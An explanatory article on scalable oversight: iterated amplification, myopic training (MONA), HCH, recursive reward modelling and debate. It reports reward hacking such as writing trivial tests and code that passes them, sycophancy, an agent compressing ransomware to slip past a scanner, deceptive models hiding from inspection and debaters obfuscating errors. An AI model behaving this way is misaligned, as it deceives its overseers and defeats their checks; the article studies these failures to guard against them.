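# Iterated amplification and myopic learners in scalable oversight

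## What problem do amplification and myopic training address?

Iterated amplification and myopic training are two proposals for training AI systems to do work that people cannot reliably check. Both come from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Iterated amplification aims to give the model a better teacher. A person works with several copies of the model, which then learns from what the group produces. In myopic training, a model gets credit only for its current action, not for what the action leads to later. This is meant to leave the model with less to gain from anything its teacher fails to notice.

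Machine-learning systems improve through feedback, but for many valuable tasks nobody knows how to produce feedback worth learning from. Amplification and myopic training both address this problem.

### Where a training signal comes from

A training signal indicates how well a learning system is doing. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the method, names labels and rewards as the familiar kinds. In supervised learning, the system sees an example with its label, such as a picture of a handwritten digit with the answer "7", and adjusts itself until it can give such answers on its own. In reinforcement learning, the system has no answer to copy. It tries something and receives a numerical reward, such as 1 for winning a game or 0 for losing.

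Machine learning theory mostly takes the training signal as given, but in practice someone has to produce it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal could come from. For some tasks an algorithm can provide it, such as a short program that counts the score in Go. For others a human provides it by labelling an image, steering a robot or judging whether a car drives "well", which no one has a formula for. For a third group, such as designing a transit system, neither an algorithm nor a human is enough.

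A transit plan for a large city is hard to judge. It fixes routes, stations, fares and decades of construction, and its merits depend on where people will live and work once the lines are open. An experienced planner comparing two such plans could say which one reads better without knowing which would serve the city better. Waiting to see the results would help, but a learner that needs thousands of trials can't wait years for each one. Christiano and colleagues call tasks like this "beyond human scale" and put economic policy and the security of a large computer network in the same class.

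For such tasks, designers usually settle for a proxy, something measurable that tends to correlate with what they want. The paper's example is user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. The two may well agree as long as nobody optimises for the measure, but a capable system that maximises reported satisfaction may do so by keeping up fraudulent appearances or by manipulating users into giving high ratings. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

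### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Proxies cause most of their problems in reinforcement learning, and the rest of the subject uses a few of its terms. For example, a delivery robot might be three moves away from a customer's door. At each point it is in some *state* (its position in the building) and takes an *action* (a move). Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "at the lift, turn left". The *reward* is the number it receives after an action. The robot might get 0 for each of the first two moves and 1 for the third, which delivers the parcel.

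The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some point onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the robot's return from the start is 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. After one move, the return from there is 0.9, and just before the last move it is 1. A *value function* assigns to each state the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy, so these three numbers are the values of the three states. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, so the first move is worth making even though it earns nothing itself, because it leads to a state of higher value.

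If γ is 0, the return of the first move is 0 whichever way the robot turns, so training no longer favours the right corridor over the wrong one. This is the myopic case. Myopic training cannot teach the robot to set something up now for a later benefit, which stops it from learning to plan a fraud but also from learning to plan a delivery. If the robot is to make deliveries, the foresight has to come from somewhere else. In the proposals discussed here, it comes from the *overseer*, meaning whoever or whatever supplies the training signal. The overseer forecasts how useful an action will be and includes that forecast in the immediate reward. The alignment literature calls such a forecast *approval*.

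### Reward hacking in one step and in several

A system engages in *reward hacking* when it earns high reward in a way its designer would not want if the designer understood what was going on. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper whose title abbreviates "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", uses this definition. Reward hacking can happen even when the learning algorithm works very well, because the reward may not express what the designer meant. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) mentions agents that exploit a bug in the simulator they train in. A more everyday example is a chatbot trained on people's ratings. People tend to rate agreement highly, so the chatbot can become sycophantic, telling users what they would like to hear.

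Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In *single-step* reward hacking, one undesired action, such as a sycophantic reply, earns high reward on its own. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired plan in which at least two steps are necessary for the high return and none of them is sufficient alone.

In one of the paper's test environments, a language model writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code, which the environment scores using those tests. The reward for the first step depends on whether the tests are valid and correct, not on how thorough they are. The multi-step hack is to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passes them without solving the problem. This increases the reward only if the model does both, because trivial tests earn no extra reward themselves and bad code would fail thorough tests. Ordinary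 reinforcement learning reinforces trivial tests because it credits the test-writing step with the reward the code later receives. Myopic training credits that step only for writing valid tests, so trivial tests have no advantage. It doesn't prevent a single-step hack that the environment also allows, in which the code recognises the expected test inputs and returns memorised outputs.

The designer has some choice over where one step ends and the next begins. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its surroundings that it could use in choosing its next action. A single very long step can therefore contain a good deal of scheming. They advise making steps no larger than the overseer can accurately evaluate.

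Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by patching: they notice bad behaviour and change the reward so that it no longer reinforces that behaviour. This works only if they notice the hack. Multi-step hacks are harder to notice because there are more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and because early steps can corrupt the evaluation of later ones. Patching can also make hacks harder to detect. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make money through a computer, which learns to send ransomware by email. A basic scanner on outgoing code would probably catch it. But if the developers then train the agent against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, it may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it.

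An overseer may also see everything a system does and still be unable to tell whether it is good. Top players took move 37 of the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016 for a blunder by AlphaGo, and later recognised it as brilliant. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a winning move is good even if no one understands it. When the reward might be wrong, a high-scoring strategy that no one understands could be a discovery, or it could be a bad strategy that has reached situations where the reward is meaningless, and a human overseer may have no way to tell which.

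### Strengthening the judge, restricting the learner

Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not restrict a learner to those strategies. Amplification aims to widen the range of strategies that humans can understand, while myopic training aims to keep the learner within that range.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes *scalable oversight* as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, rewards or critiques, in a way that keeps working after the models reach broadly human-level performance. The paper traces the idea to a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, and lists amplification as one of several techniques. Another is debate, in which a model argues both sides of a question before a human judge.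 Amplification relies on the assumption that a person who can't evaluate a whole transit plan can still break the question into parts, hand the parts to copies of the model, and put the answers together. If so, the person with the copies is a better judge, or a better example to learn from, than the person alone.

There is some evidence that help from a model can improve human judgement even when the model is unreliable. Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. The human-model pairs scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than the unaided people. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per task and results from eight participants, after the researchers excluded two others who did too well unaided to fit the design. It also tested plain conversation,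 which is very different from amplification, and used questions with an answer key, which a transit plan doesn't have.

Myopic training instead leaves the judge unchanged and rewards the learner only for what the judge can foresee. Its main appeal is that the overseer does not need to detect the hack, because a step whose only use is to prepare a later hack earns no credit for the later success. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make its present action look good to whoever is rating it.

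That remaining incentive is the best reason to combine amplification with myopic training. Myopic training reduces multi-step hacking to the easier problem of single-step hacking but doesn't solve the latter, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend pairing it with scalable oversight. Better oversight should also make the agent more capable, because a myopic learner gets its foresight from the overseer's approval, and a short-sighted overseer will tend to produce a mediocre agent. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to take a lot of resources to produce, and suggest prediction markets or entire research projects as possible sources, provided that no one computes it from the actual outcome of the agent's action. A person working with many copies of a model would seem to fit that description. Whether the combination still works in a system built from many such parts is a separate and harder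 question.

### From approval-directed agents to amplification

Amplification and myopic training both descend from *approval-directed agents*, which Paul Christiano, later the first author of the amplification paper, proposed in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after thinking it over at length, and takes the highest-rated one rather than pursuing an outcome of its own. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) explains the appeal with an argument from the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that maximises a human's eventual verdict has reason to deceive or brainwash the human. If the human evaluates the plan beforehand instead, brainwashing scores badly because the human has not yet been brainwashed.

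The same essay describes two difficulties. First, no person can inspect the billions of plans that a working system would consider, so a learned substitute has to judge them in the overseer's place, and its judgments may differ from the overseer's. Second, the overseer's judgment limits how well the agent can perform. Christiano recognized this second difficulty from the start: an approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, which are not always good moves. He proposed starting with a weak agent and an ordinary human overseer, and letting both grow more capable together.

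Amplification is an attempt to turn that remedy into a procedure. ALBA, Christiano's 2016 proposal, alternated between amplifying the current agent into a stronger overseer and training a new agent on rewards from that overseer. The second step, called *distillation*, trains a single fast model to do the work of a slow, capable group. The 2018 paper kept the alternation but used supervised learning to train its model to predict the group's answers. Christiano and colleagues treated this as a simplification and suspected that many important applications would go back to learning a reward function and maximising it. The case for a myopic learner is strongest when distillation uses rewards. The 2026 essay's author has never believed that any of the amplification algorithms would work very well, and wants to keep the approval-directed idea without them.

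A safe method also has to be *competitive*, meaning roughly as capable and as cheap as the unsafe alternatives, and this requirement shaped the whole programme. In a set of slides, Christiano (2017) gave the aim as producing aligned versions of "whatever AI systems actually work". If researchers fall short of that aim, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, unaligned systems gain influence, and society is left with a legal and political problem whose difficulty depends on how close the researchers came. Christiano would count a method as a success if the share of resources it spends on alignment falls towards zero as systems become more powerful.

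Distillation helps meet this requirement because it produces one ordinary model, so no one has to run the whole group for every question. Myopic training has more trouble meeting it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a myopic agent will, almost by definition, collect less reward than an ordinarily trained one, and that it would find a move like AlphaGo's move 37 difficult or impossible to learn. In early 2025, they advised against using the method on the systems of that time and proposed it for later systems whose plans people could no longer follow.

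## How does iterated amplification work?

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues turned the alternation of amplification and distillation into a working training program. They call the human expert H and the model in training X. H and several copies of X together form the amplified system, Amplify^H(X). To answer a question, H asks the copies easier, related questions and combines their replies. X learns to predict the resulting answer.

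X's answers are random at first, so they don't help H. But H can answer some questions without help, and X soon learns to copy those answers. H can then leave such questions to X and take on slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn. The amplified system stays slightly more capable than X throughout training, and H gradually moves from producing the answers to coordinating a group that produces them. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated X could eventually take over some of the coordinating too, for instance by suggesting subquestions.

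The amplified system doesn't have to be much better than a single copy of X. If ten copies do 10% better than one, X can still improve by imitating them, even though using ten copies for that gain is inefficient. The copies can also work one after another, so each step of a task can depend on the one before.

Iterated amplification can start only if H can break up a task and do the smallest parts unaided. OpenAI gave the example of defending a computer network, which H might split into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. One of the smallest parts might be judging whether one line in a log file is suspicious. Whether hard tasks generally break up this way is an open question.

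### Four processes running in parallel

A model like X needs millions of examples, far more than a person could answer, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model, H', to imitate H. H answers a modest number of questions with X's help, and the program keeps a transcript of each one. The transcript contains the question Q, a fixed number of subquestions, each followed by X's subanswer (Q₁, A₁, Q₂, A₂, and so on), and H's final answer A. H' learns from these transcripts to predict H's next subquestion and final answer.

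Four processes then run at the same time:

1. H answers sampled questions with the help of X, and the program stores the transcripts.
2. H' trains on the transcripts to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H' takes H's place and answers many more sampled questions with the help of X. The program keeps only each question and its final answer.
4. X trains on these pairs of questions and answers.

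The third process discards the subquestions, so X never learns how the group arrived at an answer. It has to learn its own method of getting from the question to the answer.

H' needs far less data than X because it has much less to learn. It only has to choose helpful subquestions and combine the answers, and the same few steps recur in every question of a given kind. But H has to keep supplying new transcripts throughout training, because H' must predict how H would react to X's answers, and these change as X improves, from incoherent at the start to mostly correct at the end. To keep the target from shifting too abruptly, Christiano and colleagues took the subanswers from a running average of recent versions of X rather than from the latest one.

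The designer also has to choose which questions to sample. X helps H only with the kinds of question it has been trained on, so the sample must include the questions people care about, the subquestions H will ask, and the subquestions of those. A model trained only on questions like "which of these two transit plans is better?" would be little help when H wanted to know what a comparable tram line cost to build. The mix of questions also determines how X divides its limited capacity among them. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers could specify a suitable mix in advance, but in a realistic setting they would start with the questions people care about and have to work out the rest of the mix.

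### Applying a shuffle many times

One of the 2018 tasks, *permutation powering*, is simple enough to work through in full. A *permutation*, written σ, shuffles a set by sending each item to a place, with no two items going to the same one. For example, σ could shuffle the numbers 1 to 8 by sending 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 6, and 6 back to 1. Then σ(1) is 4, and σ²(1), the result of applying the shuffle twice, is 7. The task is to find σᵏ(x), the result of starting at x and applying the shuffle k times.

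H uses one rule for even powers and another for odd ones:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Applying the shuffle 12 times is the same as applying it six times and then six times more. Applying it 13 times takes one more application at the end. H can also look up σ(x) for any single x and always gets the correct answer. Facts about the shuffle enter the amplified system only through these lookups.

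Suppose the question is σ¹³(1). H asks X for σ⁶(1), and X replies 3. H then asks X for σ⁶(3), and X replies 8. H looks up σ(8), which is 5, and gives that as the answer. X will train on the question "σ¹³(1)" with the answer "5".

X could help here only because it had already learned sixth powers. It learned them from cases in which H worked out σ⁶(1) by asking X for σ³(1), which is 2, and then for σ³(2), which is 3. X had learned third powers from cases in which H made three lookups in a row, from 1 to 4, from 4 to 7, and from 7 to 2.

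H alone can handle powers 2 and 3. Once X has learned these, H and X together can handle powers 4 to 7, because halving each of these and dropping the remainder gives 2 or 3. Once X has learned powers 4 to 7, the pair can handle 8 to 15, and two more rounds extend this to 16 to 31 and then 32 to 63. H's job never gets harder, because H always asks for two smaller powers and makes at most one lookup. In the actual program these rounds overlap, because the sample mixes small and large powers. X can learn each range once it is accurate enough on the range below, but a little accuracy is lost at every level.

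To cover the subquestions in this task, Christiano and colleagues had the program pick one of the five ranges at random and then a power within it, so a fifth of the questions are about powers 2 and 3. If the program had picked evenly among all powers from 2 to 63, about half the questions would have been about powers 32 to 63, and only 3% about powers 2 and 3, which all the others depend on.

It is also possible to run the decomposition directly, without training anything. One H asks two others for the smaller powers, each of them asks two more, and so on until every branch ends in lookups. If L(k) is the number of lookups that this tree makes for power k, the two rules give

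L(1) = 1, L(2k) = 2L(k), L(2k+1) = 2L(k) + 1,

and therefore L(k) = k. The tree for σ⁶³(x) makes 63 lookups, exactly as many as applying the shuffle one step at a time, so as an algorithm the decomposition saves nothing.

The saving comes from X. After training, X answers a question about any of these powers in one pass through a network of fixed size. During training, answering a question also takes only a few calls, because each copy of X replaces a whole branch of the tree.

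X can't do this by memorising one shuffle, because the program keeps drawing new ones at random, eventually with 64 items. X reads the whole shuffle before it answers, whereas H sees only the entries it looks up. Christiano and colleagues chose this difference because they want the method to work on material too large for a person to take in, such as a hundred-page design document. Most of the work is understanding the material, so they had X read each shuffle once and answer many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

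### What the 2018 experiments measured

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five tasks of this kind. A short hand-written program acted as H in all of them.

| Task | Question | How H breaks it up | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k shuffles? | Ask for two smaller powers, and add a lookup if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by earlier ones? | Look up the definition, then ask for the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
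| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern with gaps? | Fill the first gap with 0 and then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster of points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y? | Find the first step on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

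For comparison, the researchers trained models directly on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown". This is a good result because the aim was to match ordinary supervised learning with less information, and X was trained without the correct answers. Both methods needed to start with easy problems, so training began at size 8 and moved up towards 64 whenever X predicted at least 85% of the answers in its data.

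Amplification used about twice as much computation per question. The program calls X and H' between three and ten times to produce one answer, then trains X on that answer about ten times before discarding it, so producing the answers takes roughly as much computation as learning from them. The researchers produced the answers on a separate machine in parallel, so training did not take longer.

The benefit of amplification is that the expert does less work. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, roughly a thousand times fewer. That ratio probably overstates the benefit, because H' had only a few simple rules to learn. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need much more data, and suggested that modelling H might take a high-quality language model, which was harder to obtain in 2018 than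 it is now. They still expected the general pattern to hold, since breaking up a task is easier than solving it without help.

Most of the case for amplification remained untested. Because a program played the role of H, the experiments could not show whether people can break up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way people would do it. OpenAI left people out because they would have introduced complications, and planned to include them later. The tasks also had known correct answers, unlike the tasks the method is meant for. X learned by imitation, not by reward, and none of the five tasks gave it an incentive to mislead H. The experiments are good evidence that this kind of training can be stable and efficient even though X learns from a system that contains X, but they are almost no evidence about whether the training produces a trustworthy model.

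### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

Amplification closely resembles *expert iteration*, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) presented as a new reinforcement learning algorithm. The expert is a tree search, which slowly looks ahead through many possible continuations from the current position. A neural network, the apprentice, learns to choose the expert's moves without doing the search. The expert then uses the apprentice's quick evaluations to decide which continuations to explore, which makes the search stronger and gives the apprentice better moves to imitate.

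DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi, works in much the same way. As *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains, AlphaZero's network learns to predict the moves that the search chooses and the value of positions in the games it plays against itself. The search corresponds to H and the copies of X, and the network corresponds to X.

But the rules of a game supply an external objective, and the search improves on the network by looking for moves that lead to wins. Amplification has no external objective, so the only standard for a good answer is the way H breaks up questions and combines the replies. In the transit example, H has to decide how to weigh cost against usefulness and which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these value judgments along with the factual side of the work. They point out that if an external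 measure of quality existed, no human would need to propose a decomposition, because an AI could search for whatever predictor scored best.

OpenAI said that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while amplification builds one from scratch. Nothing outside the process therefore corrects H. A Go program that undervalues some kind of position will lose games because of it and can learn from the losses. But if H gives too little weight to the disruption caused by construction, X will learn to do the same, and there will be no final score to reveal the mistake.

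Christiano and colleagues compare both methods to dynamic programming, which solves the smallest cases of a problem first, stores the answers in a table, and looks them up when solving larger cases. In amplification, X takes the place of the table. A table could not hold the answers for every possible shuffle of 64 items, but a network that has learned the pattern can answer for shuffles it was not trained on.

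### The ideal limit, HCH

Amplification tries to approximate an ideal in which every copy of X is replaced by another person like H, who can consult further people like H, and so on without limit. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Each person in the resulting tree answers one question and may hand subquestions to others in the same position.

Nobody could build HCH, because if each person asks ten subquestions, a tree ten levels deep already contains more than a billion people. It is useful as a precise definition of what H would conclude with unlimited help from people who think like H. The definition doesn't guarantee that the conclusion would be good, since that depends on how careful H is and how well H can divide up problems.

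HCH also has a definite answer only under certain conditions. In permutation powering, every subquestion concerns a smaller power, so every branch of the tree ends and the answer at the top is determined. But if H always passes the question on unchanged and repeats the reply, then answering "yes" at every level is consistent with the definition of HCH, and so is answering "no" at every level.

The shortest-path task in the 2018 experiments comes close to this. To find the first step from x towards y, H asks X the same question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x, checks that both candidates are next to x, and keeps the one that seems closer to y. If people carried out this procedure as a tree, it would never end. It works in training because X always has some current answer, which H can check against the graph's connections and sometimes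 improve.

Even when training goes well, X differs from HCH. Christiano and colleagues hope for a model that approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H", but X learns from H', an imitation of H, so at best it approximates a team of imitations. X also predicts the amplified system's answers imperfectly, and its mistakes affect the answers it learns from next. Finally, a network of limited size may be unable to represent what the full team would conclude.

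The most important difference is that X may solve a problem as a whole, with shortcuts that no member of the team would use, because training compares only X's final answers with those of the amplified system. Christiano and colleagues see this as an advantage, because solving the pieces of a problem separately is often very inefficient. But HCH is reassuring largely because each person in it does a small, understandable piece of work, and this reassurance doesn't carry over to X. Training pushes X to agree with the amplified system on the sampled questions but doesn't determine how X will behave on questions unlike those.

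### Later uses of the name

The scheme is also known as *iterated distillation and amplification*, or IDA, and some developers now use the name for rather different methods. The company Deep Cogito released open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters in *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) and claimed to have trained them by IDA. It started from existing Llama and Qwen models and repeated two steps. First, the model uses extra computation to reach a better answer than it would give immediately. Then training builds that answer into the model's parameters, so that the model can reach it with less computation next time.

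In a footnote explaining what amplification means here, Deep Cogito compares its methods to having the model write out a chain of reasoning, verifying answers, and sampling several responses to the same question, all of which use more computation to produce an answer. In the company's description, no person chooses subquestions or decides how to combine the replies, so the method differs from the 2018 algorithm, in which a human guides the decomposition. Both alternate between a slow system and a fast model that learns from it.

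Deep Cogito's version also has a different purpose. The company calls IDA an alignment strategy, but mainly promotes it as a way to keep the overseer's intelligence from limiting the model's. Christiano's scheme makes the overseer more capable and relies on the overseer's judgments for the model's goals. Without an overseer, Deep Cogito needs another way to determine which answers are better. This is straightforward for programs, which can be tested. Deep Cogito says it uses the method in all domains, including those where no such check exists, but its announcement does not explain how answers are judged there.

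Deep Cogito's second release, *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), compares the process to AlphaGo's loop of searching and retraining, which is a better comparison than one to the 2018 algorithm. Deep Cogito claimed that its largest model, with 671 billion parameters, matched the latest version of DeepSeek's R1 with reasoning chains 60% shorter, and that training all eight of its models had cost less than $3.5 million. One would expect shorter reasoning if the model had absorbed some of the work it used to write out.

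However, these are the company's own figures, and comparing finished models can't show how much of the improvement came from the loop rather than from the data or the rest of the training. Outsiders can't easily find out, since the European Open Source AI Index lists no peer-reviewed paper or training code for a version of *Cogito* released in October 2025.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports a small experiment that gives some reason for caution about loops in which a model trains on its own best efforts. The model practised on puzzles in a small language for transforming strings of text. A program could easily generate puzzles and check every answer exactly, so the loop needed no human and no stronger model. The model improved from round to round, but the improvement did not accelerate. When the researchers allowed many attempts at each puzzle, the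 original model overtook the trained one in every training run. This suggests that the training made it easier for the model to find solutions it could already reach, without adding new ones. The experiment covers one narrow domain and did not test Deep Cogito's models. It also isn't direct evidence against the 2018 algorithm, which improves by combining answers to different, smaller questions, not by making repeated attempts at the same one.

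## How do other recursive schemes differ?

The 2018 algorithm is one of several schemes in which copies of a model help a person supervise training. The schemes differ in what they train, the training signal, what a perfect learner would end up doing, and how much they rely on myopia. A model is myopic *per step* if it chooses each output without regard to what happens afterwards. It is myopic *per episode* if it may plan ahead within one task, such as a single debate, but not across tasks.

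| Scheme | Trained models | Training signal | Ideal result | Myopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | X | Closeness to the amplified system's answer | HCH | Per step |
| Approval-based amplification | X | Rating by the amplified system | A tree of people and approval-seeking models | Per step |
| Recursive reward modelling | A series of agents, with reward models | Learned rewards, based on feedback from a person with assistants | A tree of people and reward-seeking models | Per episode at most |
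| Debate | Two copies of one model | The judge's verdict | The best strategy for winning, which one hopes is honesty | Per episode |
| Market making | A predictor and an adversary | The judge's final belief, and shifts in the prediction | The judge's belief after hearing every relevant argument | Per step, for both |

To compare them, suppose a city must choose between a tram line and express buses. The choice depends largely on how many passengers the tram would attract, and the forecast is the sum of figures for 1,024 small zones. A person can check the figure for one zone or add two figures, but can't work through the whole forecast.

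### Outer and inner alignment

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) assesses each proposal on the same four points. Six of the 11 proposals are forms of amplification.

*Outer alignment* concerns whether we would like a model that optimised for the training objective. An objective based on ratings fails this test if flattery earns the highest ratings. *Inner alignment* concerns whether training produces a model that pursues the objective. A model trained to forecast passenger numbers might instead learn to reproduce the optimism of the consultants' reports it trained on, and this would go unnoticed until the model was used on a city unlike those in the reports. A worse failure is a deceptive model, which behaves well during training so that its developers will deploy it.

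Hubinger also distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. A scheme is *training competitive* if a developer with a reasonable lead could use it to train a system without losing that lead. It is *performance competitive* if the finished system can do the work people want advanced AI for. A scheme could meet either condition without meeting the other.

Most of the 11 proposals include a check on inner alignment that the original designs lacked or left optional. In the amplification proposals, the amplified system inspects X for signs of deception with tools that partly reveal its internal workings. It can inspect X at intervals, but a deceptive model may have learned to hide by the time it is inspected. Using the inspection results as part of the training signal might prevent deception from developing, but it might also train X to pass inspections. Since deception is hard to detect directly,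 Hubinger suggests checking for a simpler property that would rule it out, and his main candidate is myopia.

### Copying the overseer or earning its approval

The 2018 experiments used *imitative amplification*. *Approval-based amplification* keeps the same amplified system but changes what X learns from it. For questions Q, the two objectives are

imitative: minimise the average of D(X(Q), Amplify^H(X)(Q))

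approval-based: maximise the average of R(Q, X(Q))

Here D measures the difference between two answers, and R is the rating that Amplify^H(X) gives after reading X's answer. Each update to X treats the amplified system as fixed.

On the tram question, H might ask copies of X for the passenger numbers in each half of the city, add them, weigh the total against the cost, and write "the tram, narrowly". Under the imitative objective, a program then compares X's answer with H's. Nobody reads X's answer to judge whether acting on it would turn out well. H presumably thought about consequences when writing the answer, and X can pick up that judgment by copying it. But if X writes a dishonest case for the buses, making it persuasive doesn't help, because the answer is still far from H's.

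A rater has to read and judge X's answer, so a persuasive answer can score well even if it is wrong. Hubinger points out that the approval objective directly rewards X for fooling H into approving.

The two objectives also lead to different ideal results. With unlimited data, model size and training time, a perfect imitator converges to HCH, the tree made up entirely of people. The tree for approval has models at every level. The top model gives the answer that a person helped by an earlier model would rate highest. That earlier model did the same for a person helped by a still earlier one, and so on down. The highest-rated answer may be one that none of these people would have written.

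This could make the system better than HCH, since people often recognise good ideas that they wouldn't have had themselves. It could also make the system worse, because people can approve a convincing plan that is flawed, and with a tram line the flaw might take years to appear. Hubinger finds it hard to give any guarantee about such a tree. He mentions that one way to get HCH back is to have the person rate X's answer by its distance from what they would have said before seeing it. The rating is then the imitative objective, measured by a person.

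Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, so X may learn more per example from human approval ratings. Hubinger isn't sure of this, since a powerful language model could also compute a fairly informative distance.

Even imitation needs a myopic learner. X's answers go back to H as subanswers, so they affect what H writes next and so what X must predict. A model that minimised its total error over many questions could make H's final answers easier to match by giving H simpler, less useful subanswers. A model that is myopic per step gains nothing by doing this. Approval also works with per-step myopia, because each rating is the complete reward for one answer.

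Hubinger also describes a hybrid, in which X imitates the amplified system and earns extra reward when its answers help H succeed at some task. The extra reward may speed up learning, and if the designers gradually remove it, the ideal result is still HCH. But a reward that depends on a long series of actions pushes X away from myopia, which makes the inspection harder.

### Recursive reward modelling

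A *reward model* learns from a person's feedback to predict how that person would score an agent's behaviour, and then supplies the rewards for training the agent. The person therefore doesn't have to rate everything the agent does. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes using the method recursively on tasks that a person can't evaluate alone. The first agent, A₁, learns from the feedback of an unaided person. A₁ then helps the person evaluate the work of A₂, A₂ helps the person evaluate the work of A₃, and so on.

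One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants help the person score the novel by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. For the transit question, the main agent would write a recommendation, and assistants would check the passenger forecast, compare the budget with the cost of similar lines, and summarise the construction schedule.

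The paper presents this as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. The person has to split up the evaluation rather than the task. This is easier if evaluating a result is easier than producing it, which the paper assumes, but the split has to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks for disruption, for example, the agent could recommend digging up every main street at once. The paper suggests having one agent propose a list of things to check and another point out what is missing.

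The paper also leaves open whether a narrow assistant's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent, or whether training can reduce them. If the mistakes stay bounded, a proof of alignment could work by induction, because each agent would be aligned if the one that helped evaluate it was.

The limit that a perfect learner would converge to is less clear here than for imitation. Hubinger draws the same kind of tree as for approval, with reward-maximising models between the people, but notes that even the limit of a single round of reward modelling is unknown. The scheme also gives up per-step myopia, so its agents can learn long-term strategies, including multi-step reward hacks. Hubinger says that if the models also lack per-episode myopia, those in different parts of the tree could compete for control of the final output.

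### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two copies of a model argue before a human judge. Each copy states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and both copies learn by playing it many times. The scheme relies on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. After training, a user can ask for the model's opening answer without holding the debate.

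Suppose the first debater says that the tram would carry 200,000 passengers a day, and the second disagrees. The first must split its figure, perhaps into 120,000 for the north of the city and 80,000 for the south. The second picks the half it disputes, and the first splits that half again. After ten splits they are arguing about one zone out of 1,024, which the judge checks. If the total was wrong, at least one half had to be wrong at every split, so an honest opponent could always find it. If the total was right, the first debater could defend it by giving correct figures at every split. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

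In debate, the judge follows one path through the argument and never sees the rest of the forecast, whereas in amplification H needs answers to all the subquestions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) nevertheless describes debate as closely related to factored cognition, the idea that people can split a hard task into manageable pieces, because a debate also ends at a claim that is easy to verify.

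Computer science offers an analogy for how much debate could achieve. Suppose the judge is a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. If the judge only checks a single proposed answer, it can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect play, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and also covers perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy, since it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

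*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) partly removes that assumption. It describes protocols in which the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected reward even when its computing time is limited. Debate still faces obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides an error so well that its opponent can't find it.

In the 2018 paper's modest experiment, an image classifier acted as the judge and saw only the few pixels of a handwritten digit that the debaters chose to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But the debaters couldn't show a false pixel, whereas people hearing arguments about trams can be told false things.

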